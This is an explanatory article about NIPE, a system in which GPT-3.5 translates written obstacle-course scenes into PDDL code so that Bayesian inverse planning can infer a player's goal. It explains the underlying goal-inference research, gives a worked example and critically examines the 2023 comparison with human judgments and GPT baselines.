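# Lance Ying and the Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE): inferring people's goals from written descriptions

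## Inferring goals from actions before June 2023

*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) presents a computer model that takes a written description of a scene, such as a player crossing an obstacle course, and assigns a probability to each goal the player might have. A large language model turns the description into code, and a separate program uses that code to work out which goal best explains the player's actions. Lance Ying, the first author, is a doctoral student at Harvard and MIT under Joshua Tenenbaum and Sam Gershman. Ying describes on a personal page a long-term aim of machines that learn and work with people as people do, and writes on the page of Gershman's laboratory of "building embodied social cognition in machines".

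Working out what others want, believe and intend is called theory of mind. NIPE infers what people want, and its method comes from nearly two decades of research on how people infer goals from movements.

### From a plan back to a goal

Inverse planning infers a goal from actions by working out which goal would make them a sensible plan. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) proposed that people understand one another in roughly this way, by running a model of rational action backwards, from actions to goals.

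Suppose an office worker gets up at noon, and a colleague wonders whether she is going to the canteen or the library. The worker goes to the canteen most days, so the colleague starts with 70% for the canteen and 30% for the library. These are the priors, the probabilities of each goal before the evidence. The worker then turns left, towards the library. She might turn left 90% of the time when going to the library and perhaps 10% of the time when going to the canteen. These are the likelihoods, the probabilities of the evidence given each goal. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.27 for the library and 0.07 for the canteen. Scaling these to add up to one gives the posteriors, the probabilities of each goal after the evidence, which are 79% for the library and 21% for the canteen.

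The colleague needed only a map of the corridor and the assumption that people seldom walk away from where they are going, not records of how library-goers walk. Models in this line usually express that assumption as a Boltzmann-rational agent, which tends to take the route to its goal that requires the least effort and is exponentially less likely to take actions that require more. The rationality parameter, β, sets how strictly the agent sticks to the easiest route, so one wrong turn counts for little when β is low but nearly rules a goal out when β is high.

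Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, wrote the calculation as

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

with the posterior on the left, the likelihood and the prior on the right, and ∝ meaning "in proportion to". They then checked whether people's judgments follow it. Sixteen people watched a dot, which the instructions described as an intelligent alien, move through a small maze with three marked goals. Each of the 99 clips stopped partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. A second group of 16 saw longer paths and rated which goal the alien had in mind at some earlier point. A third group, of 23, watched complete trips and predicted the alien's route from a new starting place.

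The formula leaves open what counts as a goal. The paper opens with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. Perhaps she is just erratic, perhaps she changed her mind, or perhaps she has posted a letter and is now off to her next errand. Baker and colleagues turned each explanation into a model, and added a rule of thumb as a rival: the goal is probably whatever the last step pointed towards. The correlation of each with people's average ratings (how closely the two rise and fall together, from -1 to 1) was:

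| Model | Goal at the pause | Goal at an earlier point | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal, noisy movement | 0.82 | 0.57 | -0.03 |
| Goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, largely because most of the paths were easy and every method gives the same answer on an easy path. The clips that distinguished the methods had a wall with a gap in it. When the alien walked around the wall instead of through the gap, and its latest steps fitted goals A and B equally well, people still rated A nearly twice as likely, because an alien heading for B would have taken the shortcut. The rule of thumb uses only the last step, so it ignored the detour and rated the two about equal. A more serious limitation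 is that no single model fitted every task best. The changing-goal model fitted the first two tasks and the intermediate-stop model fitted the third, so the experiments support inverse planning as a family of models, but the researcher still has to choose which one suits the task.

All of these models assume the agent sees the whole maze. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) dropped that assumption in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. In their best-known scenario, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene. The model has to infer the desire and the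 belief together to reach that conclusion, since neither alone explains his walk.

Over 73 such scenarios, with 16 participants, the model's inferences correlated with people's judgments at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. In a simplified version that assumed the student always knew where the trucks were, the correlations fell to 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. In another that assumed walking carried no penalty, they fell to 0.75 and 0.10. A rival model that used only motion cues, with ten weights fitted to the data, did about as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77) but reached only 0.62 on desires.

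The second experiment reversed the task. Its 176 participants saw only a person's path and had to infer where three food carts stood from what that person must have seen. The full model reached 0.91, and none of the alternatives exceeded 0.63. This is the stronger of the two results because the researchers had not developed the model for this task.

### Agents that plan badly

A Boltzmann-rational agent makes random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones because they do not think far enough ahead. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues modeled such agents in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) and called their inference method Sequential Inverse Plan Search. Their main setting, Doors, Keys & Gems, is a maze in which an agent wants one of three colored gems. Locked doors block the way, and each key can be used only once. An agent can therefore ruin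 its chances, for instance by using its only key on the first of two locked doors on the way to the blue gem.

In the model, the agent draws a random search budget, which limits how many situations it may examine. It then searches for a route, favoring situations that look close to the goal, with some randomness. When the budget runs out, the agent carries out its partial plan, and it plans again when that plan ends or something unexpected happens.

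The observer's side keeps a set of hypotheses, each combining a guess at the goal with a guess at the current plan. After every observed move, the program extends the plans that have run out and gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the move. From time to time it replaces the weak ones with fresh goals and plans. Since it extends plans only when it must, it avoids solving the whole maze in advance for every possible goal, which the standard alternative required.

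That alternative was Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with a Boltzmann-rational agent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave one version of it an unfair advantage by showing it the observed paths beforehand. On ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed, their method correlated with people's goal judgments at 0.89 and that version at 0.51. It did worse because Boltzmann noise makes undoing a step fairly probable under any goal, so when an agent doubled back for a forgotten key, it went on favoring the wrong gem. However, the human data came from a pilot with eight people, and the version with the advantage was slightly more accurate at identifying the true gem late in a path (80% against 74%), though less accurate earlier. In May 2025, Zhi-Xuan reported in *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming* that the method by then ran faster than real time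 and could handle hundreds of possible goals.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues described the maze in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard language for stating what actions exist, when they are allowed and what they change. An entry for unlocking a door might require that the agent stands next to the door and holds a key, and state that afterwards the door is open and the key is gone. General-purpose planning programs can take any world described in PDDL and search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. A programmer can change the rules of the maze by editing the entries, without changing the planner.

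But a programmer does have to edit it. Participants in these studies were told in words much of what they needed to know, such as that aliens cannot pass through walls but can use gaps, or that a diner prefers one cart to another. Researchers wrote the same facts into the models' code by hand, separately for each world. A person who is told that a key in today's maze opens only doors of a different color adjusts at once, but none of these models could process that sentence. Baker and colleagues had raised the wider problem in 2017, when they left open whether their approach could extend to beliefs that people express in language, such as what Harold believes Julie wants him to think.

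### The 2023 dispute over language models

Large language models, by contrast, accepted any sentence, but early in 2023 it was unclear whether they could reason about the people in it. The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave several of them false-belief tasks, a classic test for children. In one, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and Sam, who cannot see inside, reads the label. The correct answer is that she believes the bag contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 answered 93% of such tasks correctly, about the level of a nine-year-old, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026). Kosinski argued that either language models had acquired theory of mind, or the tests psychologists had relied on for decades do not measure it.

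Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed a detail in each of Kosinski's stories. When the bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" was made transparent, GPT-3.5 still assigned a 95% probability to Sam believing it held chocolate. The probability was 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the false label herself. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out, and GPT-3.5 assigned a 99% probability to Mark thinking the cat was still in the basket. Ullman had to correct an earlier version of the paper because a stray double space in one prompt had flipped the result.

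Ullman argued that a few failures can be more informative than a high average score. He compared this to a machine that gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, which suggests that it has probably memorized a table. Ullman also rejected the dilemma, arguing that a test can be valid for children and still prove little about a machine, because people judging a mind consider how it probably reached its answer as well as the answer itself.

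Ullman tested one model on a few cases. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) tested 15 language models on six sets of tasks. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's posture. Scores ranged from 96% on the oldest set, short stories about moving triangles and circles, to less than always giving the most common answer would earn on stories about social blunders. They also noticed that Kosinski's set contained only stories in which the belief is false, so a program that repeated the label would have passed. When they added stories with true labels and alterations like Ullman's, the models did worse on the altered stories.

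Newer systems have long since replaced the ones in these findings, so the findings cannot settle what a language model of late 2026 can do. Even GPT-4's results soon looked better. In the version Kosinski published in 2024, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). The same overview cites other work from 2024 that put GPT-4 at human level on false-belief tasks and above it on irony. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* still raises the objection to the method, warning that structured tasks may overstate how robust the ability is.

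Ying and colleagues sided with the skeptics in June 2023. They objected to drawing broad conclusions from a few templated stories, and cited evidence that language models of the time planned poorly. Poor planning matters because an observer who cannot plan a route through a maze has no good way of telling which routes are sensible.

### Translating sentences into programs

One response was to use the language model only to handle language. *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, June 2023) proposed this under the name "rational meaning construction". Wong and co-author Tenenbaum also co-wrote the NIPE paper.

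The proposal depends on probabilistic programs, which are programs that make random choices. For tug-of-war, one of the subjects Wong and colleagues use, a program might draw a random strength for each player and then let the stronger team win most matches. Each run produces one imaginary tournament, and many runs show which outcomes are likely. If someone reports that Ann's team beat Tom's, the program can in effect discard every run where that did not happen, and the remaining runs show how strong Ann probably is. This is the same step from prior to posterior as before, now applied to any situation a programmer can describe in code.

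In rational meaning construction, a language model writes that code. It translates background facts into definitions, reports into conditions that the program's runs must meet, and questions into queries. A separate inference procedure then computes the answer. A bad translation still spoils the result, but a person can read the code and find the mistake, and correct code gives consistent probabilities. Wong and colleagues contrast this with adding special-purpose tools to a language model, such as a calculator or a database, which in their view brings back the old problem of building each piece of knowledge by hand. They hope that language can eventually supply whole new world models too. They describe their paper as prospective and its examples as minimal, so in June 2023 the idea still needed to be tested against human judgments in a more difficult setting.

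NIPE applies this idea to goals. It models the person as a planner and uses PDDL to state the rules of the world. Its setting is based on Doors, Keys & Gems, but with trophies instead of gems and the whole maze described in a paragraph of English.

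## How NIPE turns a written scene into probabilities over goals

In one scene that Ying and colleagues wrote for NIPE, a gold trophy stands behind a green door, a silver trophy behind a yellow door and a red one, and a bronze trophy behind a red door. Keys lie around the course, and each opens only doors of a different color from its own. Alice, the player, picks up a red key.

A person can reason that the red key opens the green door, so Alice probably wants gold. She might want silver, since the key also opens the yellow door, but then she would need another key for the red door. If she wanted bronze, the red key would be no use to her. NIPE computes a probability for each trophy from the same paragraph. It has GPT-3.5 translate the text into code, builds a small world from that code, and then compares Alice's actions with the most efficient way to reach each trophy.

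### From sentences to code

GPT-3.5 needs no special training to translate a scene into code. Its prompt contains two or three examples, each pairing an English scene with code that a person wrote for it, followed by the new scene. The model follows these examples to write code for the new scene. Ying and colleagues drew the examples at random from a set they kept separate from the scene being translated. They chose GPT-3.5 over the stronger GPT-4 to show that a less capable model can handle this narrower task.

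They set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each next word, to 1.2. At 1, a language model picks words according to its own probabilities. At 1.2, it is somewhat more likely to pick unlikely words, so two runs on one paragraph can produce different code. A checking step discards any code that does not parse or run, such as code with a missing bracket, and GPT-3.5 tries again until its code passes. Code that misinterprets a sentence can still pass if it runs.

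For the red-key scene, the code is a short form with labeled entries. It names the player and the three trophies and assigns each trophy to a room. It then lists the doors in front of each room (green for Room A, yellow and red for Room B, red for Room C) and the colors of the keys. The English paragraph doesn't mention rooms, but the map-building program's input format includes them, and GPT-3.5 adds them by following the examples. The last entry records what Alice did.

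### From code to a world

Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) explain in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* that a planning problem in PDDL has two files. The domain file holds the general rules, including the actions, while the problem file holds the objects, starting state and goal of one particular situation. NIPE fills in the two files from different sentences.

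Sentences about the layout determine the situation. "The bronze trophy is behind a red door" becomes a condition that the map has to meet. A map generator then picks a random grid that meets all the conditions, which gives Alice and every object a definite square. Some scenes have no doors or keys and state the distances outright, so little of the map is left to chance.

The description of the red-key scene gives no distances, so NIPE has to choose some to build a grid, and its later calculations depend on how many moves each trophy takes. A full Bayesian treatment would average over many possible maps. Ying and colleagues used one map and one translation per scene because the answers varied little between samples in pilot runs. They had restricted the generator heavily, so few maps fitted any one description. That seems a fair shortcut for a small obstacle course, but a vague description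 of a large building would fit many different maps, and relying on one could give misleading results.

Sentences about the rules become PDDL actions. This is the action for unlocking a door when the key has to match, shortened from the paper's version and with plainer names:

```
(:action unlock
  :parameters   (?player ?key ?door)
  :precondition (and (has ?player ?key)
                     (locked ?door)
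                     (next-to ?player ?door)
                     (same-color ?key ?door))
  :effect       (and (not (locked ?door))
                     (not (has ?player ?key))))
```

The last line of the precondition gives the color rule, and the last line of the effect uses up the key. In the original code, "next-to" is a set of four coordinate comparisons, one for each side of the door, and "same-color" tests whether the key and the door share a color.

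The different-color rule needs one change, to the last line of the precondition. This too is an illustration, not NIPE's own output:

```
(not (same-color ?key ?door))
```

In the paper's example of rule translation, Ying and colleagues prompt GPT-3.5 with the matching-color version of the unlock action and want it to write the different-color version when a new scene requires it. This takes more than copying, but they allow the model to rewrite only that action, and they keep the rest of the domain file fixed. The example therefore shows a language model editing one action in a file that people had written, which is much easier than writing the whole file.

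NIPE turns sentences about what Alice did into either single moves or subgoals, which are states of affairs that she brings about on the way to her trophy. "Alice walks 3 steps east" becomes three single moves, while "Alice picks up two keys" becomes a subgoal. In the red-key scene, the subgoal is that Alice has a red key. This doesn't specify her route to the key, so the writer of a scene can leave the route out.

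A subgoal can still be strong evidence. Suppose gold is behind two doors, silver behind one and bronze behind none, and any key opens any door. If Alice picks up two keys, gold is the only goal for which she needs both. The second key would be a detour if she wanted silver, and both would be detours if she wanted bronze. Some scenes include a rule that players lose points for taking more keys than they need, which gives human readers a reason to assume, as the planner already does, that players avoid unnecessary keys. However, the paper's formulas cover only sequences of single actions, and Ying and colleagues do not explain how a subgoal enters them.

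### From a world to probabilities

Given the map and the rules, a search algorithm called A* finds the plan that takes the least effort to reach each trophy. A* extends the most promising partial route first, ranking each by the effort so far plus an estimate of the effort remaining. As long as the estimate is never too high, the first complete plan A* selects takes the least effort. The total includes any detour to fetch a key, so a trophy two squares away can take a lot of effort to reach if it is behind two locked doors.

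Write C(g) for the cost of the shortest plan to goal g from the starting position. NIPE's prior is

P(g) ∝ 1 / C(g)

so a trophy that costs twice as much to reach starts out half as probable. The likelihood comes from a Boltzmann-rational agent. In situation s, the probability that an agent with goal g takes action a is

P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

where Q(s, a) is the negative cost of reaching g by a plan that begins with a, and the sum runs over every action a′ open to the agent at that point. With β at 1, an action that adds 2 to the cost of the trip is e², or about 7.4, times less probable than the best one. With β at 2 it is about 55 times less probable.

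The posterior multiplies the prior by the probability of each action in turn:

P(g | a₁, …, aₜ) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(aₜ | sₜ, g)

With only three trophies, the program can compute this product for each one and divide by the total. The answer is exact for the given map and rules. NIPE takes its overall design, a planner inside a Bayesian program with the rules in PDDL, from the Sequential Inverse Plan Search of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. Unlike that method, NIPE assumes that the agent plans perfectly and that its only errors are some noise in its moves. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out systematic mistakes. The omission probably matters little when a scene includes one or two sensible actions.

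### A worked example: walking past the silver trophy

In another scene from the paper, the gold trophy is 2 steps east of Alice, the silver 3 steps south and the bronze 5 steps south. Alice walks 4 steps south. Ying and colleagues do not report the value of β they used. The numbers below assume that β is 1, the grid is open on all sides, each move or pickup adds 1 to the length of a plan, and Alice can pick up only the trophy she is after.

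Gold then takes 3 actions (two moves and the pick-up), silver 4 and bronze 6. The priors are in the ratio 1/3 to 1/4 to 1/6, so they are 4/9 for gold, 3/9 for silver and 2/9 for bronze.

Alice's first step is south. If she wants silver or bronze, this is the best move, and each of the other three directions would add two steps to her trip, one out and one back. The probability of going south is therefore 1 / (1 + 3e⁻²), or 0.71. If she wants gold, the best move is east and going south adds two steps, so the probability of going south is e⁻² / (1 + 3e⁻²), or 0.10. For each of her next two steps, the probability of the step if she wants gold drops to 0.06, because north and east now both lead back towards the gold and share most of the probability.

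Silver and bronze are in the same direction, so these three steps support them equally, and silver stays ahead by 3 to 2, as it was at the start.

After the third step, Alice is standing on the silver trophy's square. If she wants silver, she can pick it up in one action. Walking on first would take three: a step away, a step back and the pick-up. This is true in all four directions, so the probability of another step south is e⁻² / (1 + 4e⁻²), or 0.09. If she wants bronze, south is still the best move, with a probability of 0.71. The fourth step is therefore about eight times as probable if she wants bronze as if she wants silver, which is more than enough to overturn silver's lead of 3 to 2.

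| Steps south | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 33% | 22% |
| 1 | 10% | 54% | 36% |
| 2 | 1% | 59% | 40% |
| 3 | under 1% | 60% | 40% |
| 4 | under 1% | 16% | 84% |

At the end, Alice is one step from both silver and bronze, so her final position doesn't show which one she wants. But she had already reached silver and left it, which suggests that her goal is bronze. NIPE gave bronze a much higher probability than silver, as people did.

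With β at 2, bronze rises to about 97%. With β at 0.5, it gets only 67% and silver keeps 32%.

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper about a human and a robot who collect gems together, provides some evidence that values in this range are reasonable. It uses the same kind of agent but writes the noise as a temperature T, equal to 1/β. Of nine values between 0.0625 and 16, T = 1 gave the best overall match with people's judgments. When people saw only the team's actions and heard no instruction, T = 2 (β = 0.5) matched best. The paper also gives every goal the same prior. In Alice's scene, with β at 1, equal priors would leave silver and bronze tied after three steps and put bronze at 89% after four. All these settings end up favoring bronze, which suggests that the ranking in this scene depends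 more on the planning assumption than on the exact numbers.

### What people built by hand

The language model supplies the particulars of a scene. People supplied nearly everything needed to reason about them:

| Part of NIPE | Source |
|---|---|
| Trophies, doors and keys in the scene | GPT-3.5, from the text |
| What Alice did | GPT-3.5, from the text |
| When a key opens a door | GPT-3.5, as an edit to one action |
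| The other actions in the rule-translation example | Fixed in advance |
| The grid and the map generator | Built by hand |
| The planner | A standard algorithm that the researchers chose |
| The prior and the Boltzmann-rational agent | Fixed by hand |
| The paired examples in the prompt | Annotated by hand |

Someone who can't code can therefore describe a new obstacle course to NIPE, but not a new kind of world. For NIPE to reason about a cook in a kitchen, a programmer would have to write or choose another PDDL domain and build something that generates kitchens. Ying and colleagues consider the ease of swapping domains an advantage of PDDL.

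NIPE's model of the agent is just as fixed. A person who reads that Alice is tired or careless, or that she has never liked gold, would adjust their guesses about her goal. In NIPE, those details ought to change β or the prior, but the translation step has no way to encode them. A later system, described in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025), derives the model of the agent from the description as well.

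### When the code is valid but wrong

Suppose that in the red-key scene GPT-3.5 leaves out the "not" and writes the ordinary matching rule. The code still runs, and on a map with one key of each color, A* still finds a plan for every trophy. But now the red key opens the red door, so bronze becomes the best explanation of what Alice did, and gold, the sensible guess, becomes a poor one. Later steps can't catch the error because they all use the code without checking it.

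Ying and colleagues acknowledge that NIPE uses Bayesian inference to work out Alice's goal but not to translate the text. The final percentages therefore reflect uncertainty about her goal but not about what the text means, and the 84% for bronze assumes that the translation is right. They suggest that future versions could also model how a situation gives rise to the sentences describing it, perhaps with a language model supplying the likelihood. NIPE could then weigh different readings of the text against each other.

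Ying and colleagues did not measure translation errors separately, but others have since measured them in similar tasks. *Planetarium* (2024) is a benchmark for turning descriptions of standard planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks, into PDDL. GPT-4o, a newer model than the one in NIPE, produced code that looked valid 94.4% of the time but was correct only 24.8% of the time. A filter like NIPE's, which only checks that code is valid, would have let most of those mistakes through.

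Newer models have largely closed that gap on the same kind of puzzle. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, ran three models on about 60 Planetarium problems, giving each model one worked example and up to two chances to repair its code. The code matched the reference in meaning for 41.7% of problems with GPT-4.1-mini, 98.3% with GPT-5.5 and 100% with Opus 4.7. The models received a correct domain file, so the test covers the layout half of NIPE's translation but not the rules. Rosa and colleagues also had a language model compare the code with the English description and reject mismatches. They checked 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with only 13, so this check is a weak safeguard.

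Another kind of error occurs when a sentence has no counterpart in the code. Balyo and colleagues gave six models from 2025 a set of 90 goals in everyday English and told them to decline the half that the available PDDL vocabulary could not express. The models were right 92% to 96% of the time. Across all six, they produced code for an inexpressible goal 18 times and declined an expressible one 9 times. NIPE's vocabulary is small, and its example prompts give GPT-3.5 no way to decline. If a scene mentioned that the green door sticks and takes several tries to open, GPT-3.5 would probably write valid code for a course where it opens at once, and NIPE would then calculate the posterior as if the gold were easier to reach than it is.

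## The 2023 test against people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Ying and colleagues tested whether NIPE guesses goals as people do. They wrote 18 scenes from a "gameshow" in which Alice crosses an obstacle course to reach a gold, silver or bronze trophy, and gave them to people, to NIPE, and to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answering without a planner. They reported this small experiment in a workshop paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

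This table gives one example of each of the four scene variants. The last column is the guess that follows from the rules, not what participants answered.

| Variant | Layout | What Alice does | Sensible guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic keys: any key opens any door | Gold behind two doors, silver behind one, bronze behind none | Takes one key | Silver, perhaps gold |
| Same-color keys | Gold and silver behind a yellow door, bronze behind a red one | Takes a red key | Bronze |
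| Different-color keys | Gold and silver behind a green door, bronze behind a red one | Takes a red key | Gold or silver |
| Spatial: no doors or keys | Gold 5 steps east, silver 3 south, bronze 5 west of silver | Walks one step south | Silver, perhaps bronze |

In both color examples, Alice takes a red key, and only the bronze trophy is behind a red door. The key suggests that she wants the bronze trophy under the matching rule, but another trophy under the different-color rule.

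Ying and colleagues recruited 46 native English speakers from the US and UK through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person read seven scenes and rated every trophy from 1 ("definitely not this trophy") to 7 ("definitely this trophy"). Participants had to wait 45 seconds before answering each scene, or 90 seconds for the spatial scenes. Between 14 and 16 people rated each scene.

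The LLM-only baselines were fixed March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They received the participants' instructions, the scene, the question and the required answer format, but no solved examples, and they answered on the same scale of 1 to 7. Because a language model's answers vary from run to run, Ying and colleagues collected many answers to each scene, discarded any in the wrong format and averaged the rest.

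### How closely each model matched people

With three trophies in each of 18 scenes, there are 54 average human ratings to predict. The correlations with them were:

| Model | Correlation (R) | 95% interval | Variation accounted for (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPE | 0.927 | 0.877 to 0.953 | 86% |
| GPT-4 alone | 0.658 | 0.403 to 0.79 | 43% |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 0.100 | -0.145 to 0.361 | 1% |

The intervals come from 1,000 random resamples of the data, with the correlation recalculated each time. NIPE's interval lies entirely above GPT-4's. The interval for GPT-3.5 includes zero, so the model's ratings may have had no overall relation to people's.

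Correlation suits this comparison because it ignores differences in scale. A person can give two trophies a 6 each, while NIPE's three probabilities must add up to 100%. But for the same reason, a high correlation doesn't show that NIPE is as confident as people are. The correlation would have been the same if NIPE's probabilities had all been twice as far from one third.

NIPE matched people well in all four variants. GPT-4 did well with generic and same-color keys and moderately well on the spatial scenes, but its correlation was near zero under the different-color rule. GPT-3.5's correlation was near zero on the spatial scenes and negative under the different-color rule.

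GPT-3.5's result was negative because it followed the pattern expected of a model that applies the ordinary matching rule to a different-color scene. Such a model tends to give high ratings to the trophies that people rate low, and low ratings to those that people rate high. GPT-4's near-zero figure probably reflects opposite results cancelling out rather than ratings unrelated to people's, because Ying and colleagues found that it predicted people well in some of these scenes and gave nearly the opposite ratings in others.

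GPT-4's overall score of 0.658 therefore depends partly on how many different-color scenes the experiment contained, and would probably have been higher with fewer of them. The unusual rule is still a fair test, since people easily follow a new rule given in one sentence, which earlier inverse-planning models could not do at all. However, the single overall correlation does not show that GPT-4 was close to people on the easier half of the variants.

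### Two scenes that GPT-4 got wrong

In one different-color scene, gold and silver are behind a yellow door, bronze is behind a red door, and Alice takes a yellow key. According to the text, yellow keys can open green or red doors but not yellow ones. Players also lose points for taking more keys than they need, and readers may assume that players use every key they take.

The yellow key opens the red door but not the door to gold and silver, so she almost certainly wants bronze. People and NIPE both favored bronze and rated gold and silver about equally low. In the one response that Ying and colleagues reprint, GPT-4 rated gold 6, silver 6 and bronze 1. It explained, wrongly on both points, that the yellow key would open the yellow door and could not open the red one.

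GPT-4 misapplied the rule about keys, but its inference from Alice's action to her goal is sound. If keys did open doors of their own color, she would probably want gold or silver, and equal ratings would be right because those two share a door.

The second failure, which more directly involves inferring a goal from actions, occurred in the earlier scene where Alice walks past the silver trophy towards the bronze. Both GPT models rated silver highest, while people and NIPE strongly favored bronze. Ying and colleagues suggest that the models may have preferred silver because it was closer. But silver was closer only from where Alice started, so if this explanation is right, the models gave too little weight to her walking past it.

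Another spatial scene distinguishes even more clearly between judging by distance and reasoning about Alice's plan. Gold is 1 step east of Alice, silver is 3 steps south of her, and bronze is 3 steps east of silver. Alice walks 3 steps east. She is then 2 steps from gold, 3 from bronze and 6 from silver. A rule that picks the nearest trophy would choose gold, but Alice has already walked past gold, and her path is the first half of a shortest route to bronze. The paper doesn't give the ratings for this scene, so the scene shows what the spatial variant tests but not how any model did on it.

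### How fair the comparison was

The prompt for NIPE's translator, a version of GPT-3.5, included two or three gameshow scenes with correct code before each new scene. The baselines' prompts included no solved scenes. One of the printed translation examples is a different-color scene, but its code covers only the layout and Alice's action. The translator therefore still had to work out the rule, but the examples showed it which details of a scene matter. A fairer comparison would have given GPT-4 two or three solved scenes too, including one with the unusual rule.

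The baselines also had little chance to reason before answering. In the printed example, the prompt asks GPT-4 to rate the trophies and explain, and GPT-4 gives its ratings first. A language model generates each word from the words before it, so an explanation that follows the ratings can't improve them. The human participants had at least 45 seconds to think before they could answer, although Ying and colleagues describe the baselines as replicating the conditions of the human experiment.

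*Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting* (Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey, 2023), from two months earlier, suggests how much this could matter. It tested GPT models on 16 short stories about what people believe. In one, Sarah leaves her shoes under her dress, and her sister borrows them and puts them back under the bed. The question is whether Sarah assumes they are still under the dress. Asked directly, GPT-4 answered nearly 80% of such questions correctly, compared with 87% for people. When the prompt included two solved stories and an instruction to think step by step, GPT-4 reached 100%, and GPT-3.5 rose by 41 percentage points to 91%. Used alone, the solved stories raised GPT-3.5's score by 25 points and the instruction raised it by 6.

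These gains may not carry over to the gameshow. The solved stories had the same structure as the test stories, with someone missing a change while they were away, and none required planning a route. Part of GPT-3.5's gain also came from getting it to commit to an answer, since it had often replied that the story didn't give enough information. But the yellow-key failure looks like a mistake that working through the rule first might prevent. Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey's results make it likely that the 2023 baselines understated what GPT-4 could do, but they don't show by how much.

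Ying and colleagues raised part of this problem when they called for tests with step-by-step prompting, particularly on the spatial scenes. In a second workshop version of the paper, they added that language models might favor gold over silver because gold is usually more valuable, and that future experiments should vary the prompts to control for this. Neither printed failure shows such a bias, since GPT-4 rated gold and silver equally in the first and both models preferred silver in the second.

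Unlike the baselines, NIPE has examples, hand-built rules and maps, and a program for planning and inference. Ying and colleagues did not test a version without the inference program, in which a language model would read the translated code and rate the trophies itself. The gap between 0.927 and 0.658 therefore can't be credited to Bayesian inference alone.

They also didn't include a simple rule of thumb as a rival, though Baker and colleagues had done so in 2009. In many of the key scenes, a program that checked only which doors Alice's key can open might come close to people's ratings. It would make no predictions about the spatial scenes, which is another reason those scenes are more informative.

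### What the human data can support

The 54 ratings provide closer to 18 independent cases, one per scene. A model that misreads a scene will usually get all three of its trophies wrong, and NIPE's probabilities for two trophies determine the third. The paper doesn't specify whether the resampling drew individual ratings or whole scenes. If it drew individual ratings, the intervals are probably too narrow. NIPE's lead over these baselines is large enough that it would probably remain under a stricter calculation. The results for single variants are less secure, since the 18 scenes are divided among four variants, an average of four or five each.

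It's also hard to tell how good 0.927 is without knowing how well people agree with each other. A common check is to split the participants into two random halves and correlate their average ratings, but Ying and colleagues don't report this. If the halves correlated at about 0.93, NIPE would predict one group of people about as well as another group does, but if they correlated at 0.99, NIPE would still be missing a systematic pattern in people's ratings.

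They did use agreement to decide whose answers to keep, excluding six participants who had disagreed with the majority about the most likely trophy in at least five of their seven scenes. This is a lenient standard. Someone who picked among three trophies at random would fail it only about 57% of the time, so it mainly removes people who did no better than guessing.

The exclusion rule could also remove people who read carefully but misunderstood one thing. A participant who missed the word "different" in the different-color scenes would repeatedly disagree with the majority and make the same mistake as the GPT models. Excluding such people would make the human averages look more rational and the models' errors look less human. The paper doesn't break down the six excluded participants by variant. A separate attention check, such as asking participants to restate the key rule, would have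 avoided the problem.

The records of the experiment contain some smaller faults:

- Because of a mix-up, some participants in the generic-key group saw a scene from the different-color group, and the reverse. Ying and colleagues corrected this partway through.
- The paper describes each participant as seeing seven scenes from one variant, but 18 scenes are too few to give all four variants seven each.
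- The main text gives 30 sampled answers per scene for the language models, while the appendix gives 20.

The number of samples hardly matters, since the average of 20 answers would usually be close to the average of 30. The first two faults could matter more, because it is unclear which scenes each person compared. For instance, reading a matching-color scene just before a different-color one might make the unusual rule stand out or cause confusion.

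### Whether people are the right standard

The average human rating is the target for all of these numbers, which fits Ying's stated aim of evaluating how human-like machine intelligence is. Ying, Collins and colleagues later defended this choice at length in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), arguing that anyone who calls a system human-like should compare it with data from actual people and keep the uncertainty and disagreement in those data.

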